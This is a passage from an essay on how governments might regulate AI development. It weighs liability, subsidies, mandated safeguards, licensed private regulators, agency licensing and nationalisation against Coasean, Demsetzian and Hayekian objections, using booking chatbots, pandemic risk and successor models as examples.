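If the developer were fully liable to outsiders, the safeguard would save it $30m in damages, more than enough to cover the $5m shortfall. But if outsiders could prove only a tenth of their losses, the developer would save only $3m and still be $2m short. A tax of about seven cents on each of the 30 million outsiders would cover the gap, and each would get a dollar's worth of protection in return.

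A subsidy has the same weakness as buying the park in Calabresi and Melamed's example, because the developer would have a reason to hide how much its customers were paying and claim more than $2m. A rule requiring the safeguard would avoid this, since the government would need to know only that the total benefit was above $20m. The developer would bear the $2m loss or pass it on. But if running the rule cost more than the net gain of $25m a year, Coase's option of doing nothing would be best.

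### Rival views of the line

David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale would mostly rely on markets and liability. *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State* offers a theoretical basis for this kind of position, arguing that people tend to reach efficient agreements once the government has defined their rights and enforces their contracts. That argument fits the booking chatbot well, but it does not address harms that exceed a developer's assets or victims who could not have negotiated beforehand.

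Others want private bodies to do most of the regulating under public supervision. In *Regulatory Markets*, the latest version of their proposal for licensed private regulators, Hadfield and Clark (2026) aim to solve two problems. They say that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements for AI, and that when governments leave this work to industry, private groups end up making choices about values that should belong to accountable institutions. They note that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry but in 2024 called for a market in AI testing companies. Dean Ball's plan for voluntary certification also relies on private bodies.

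Private regulation works best when the government can measure the result. The government could check how often companion chatbots respond properly to simulated users in crisis, and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients kept failing. It cannot check a regulator's record at preventing pandemics this way, because even a careless regulator may oversee many years without a pandemic. Hadfield and Clark say that their approach will not suit every circumstance.

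Licensing would give the government a more direct role. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Amodei's 2026 principles would let an agency stop training or deployment. Licensing fits the decision about successor models because the agency can act before any harm occurs, without anyone having to sue. It would be excessive for a travel chatbot because it would delay products to prevent mistakes that a refund can fix.

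Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, argued for nationalisation in a 2023 article in Politico. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders favour a public AI system that would compete with private ones. Their proposal would give users another choice but would not stop a private developer from taking risks. Nationalisation could stop private developers from racing, but the case for it depends on a government being more careful as an owner than as a regulator. The record of public facilities under US environmental law is a reason to doubt that it would be.

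### Do governments do any better?

Many economists object that proposals like these compare real markets with imaginary governments. Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), and argued that economists should compare real institutions, each with its own faults. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together in a way no central planner could. *Government v. Coase*, a Cato Institute article about smoking, argues that politics creates far greater externalities than it removes, because political decision-makers bear fewer of the consequences of their choices than private ones do.

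Nuclear power shows how much harm a regulator's mistakes can do. Bryan and Teodoridis recount that researchers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven" designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either efficiency or safety. An AI agency could repeat the mistake by requiring every developer to use today's best alignment method. Specifying the required result and letting developers choose the method would reduce that danger.

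The comparison Demsetz argues for can come out differently for different decisions. Suppose an agency prevents only half of the harm it oversees, costs $20m a year to run, and costs the public another $80m a year through delays and mistakes. If biological misuse would otherwise cause $1bn of expected harm a year, the agency prevents $500m of harm for $100m, so it is worth having. If booking chatbots would otherwise cause $30m of uncompensated harm a year, it prevents $15m of harm for the same $100m, so it is not worth having.

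Hayek's argument also applies better to some decisions than to others. A travel agency knows things about its customers that no regulator could collect, and the price it will pay for a better model reflects that knowledge. But no price reflects what outsiders would pay to avoid a pandemic, and much of the relevant knowledge is in a few developers' test results, which a regulator could demand to see. The smoking article's complaint about politicians who don't bear the consequences of their decisions applies at least as well to a developer that takes into account only one four-thousandth of the lives it puts at risk.

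Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) describes this kind of comparison between institutions as an important part of Coase's legacy. The comparison has a practical limit, though, because officials could use a power created for one decision in other decisions, or for political ends. That risk counts against creating the power, but it is hard to estimate and easy to leave out.

The comparison also needs records of how each arrangement has performed, and these are missing for the most dangerous decisions. Nobody has seen either a market or an agency manage several generations of AI that help build their successors. A legislature could give an agency power over successor models for three years and require it to publish how many projects it delayed, for how long, and what its tests found. Lawmakers would then have some evidence when deciding whether to renew the power.
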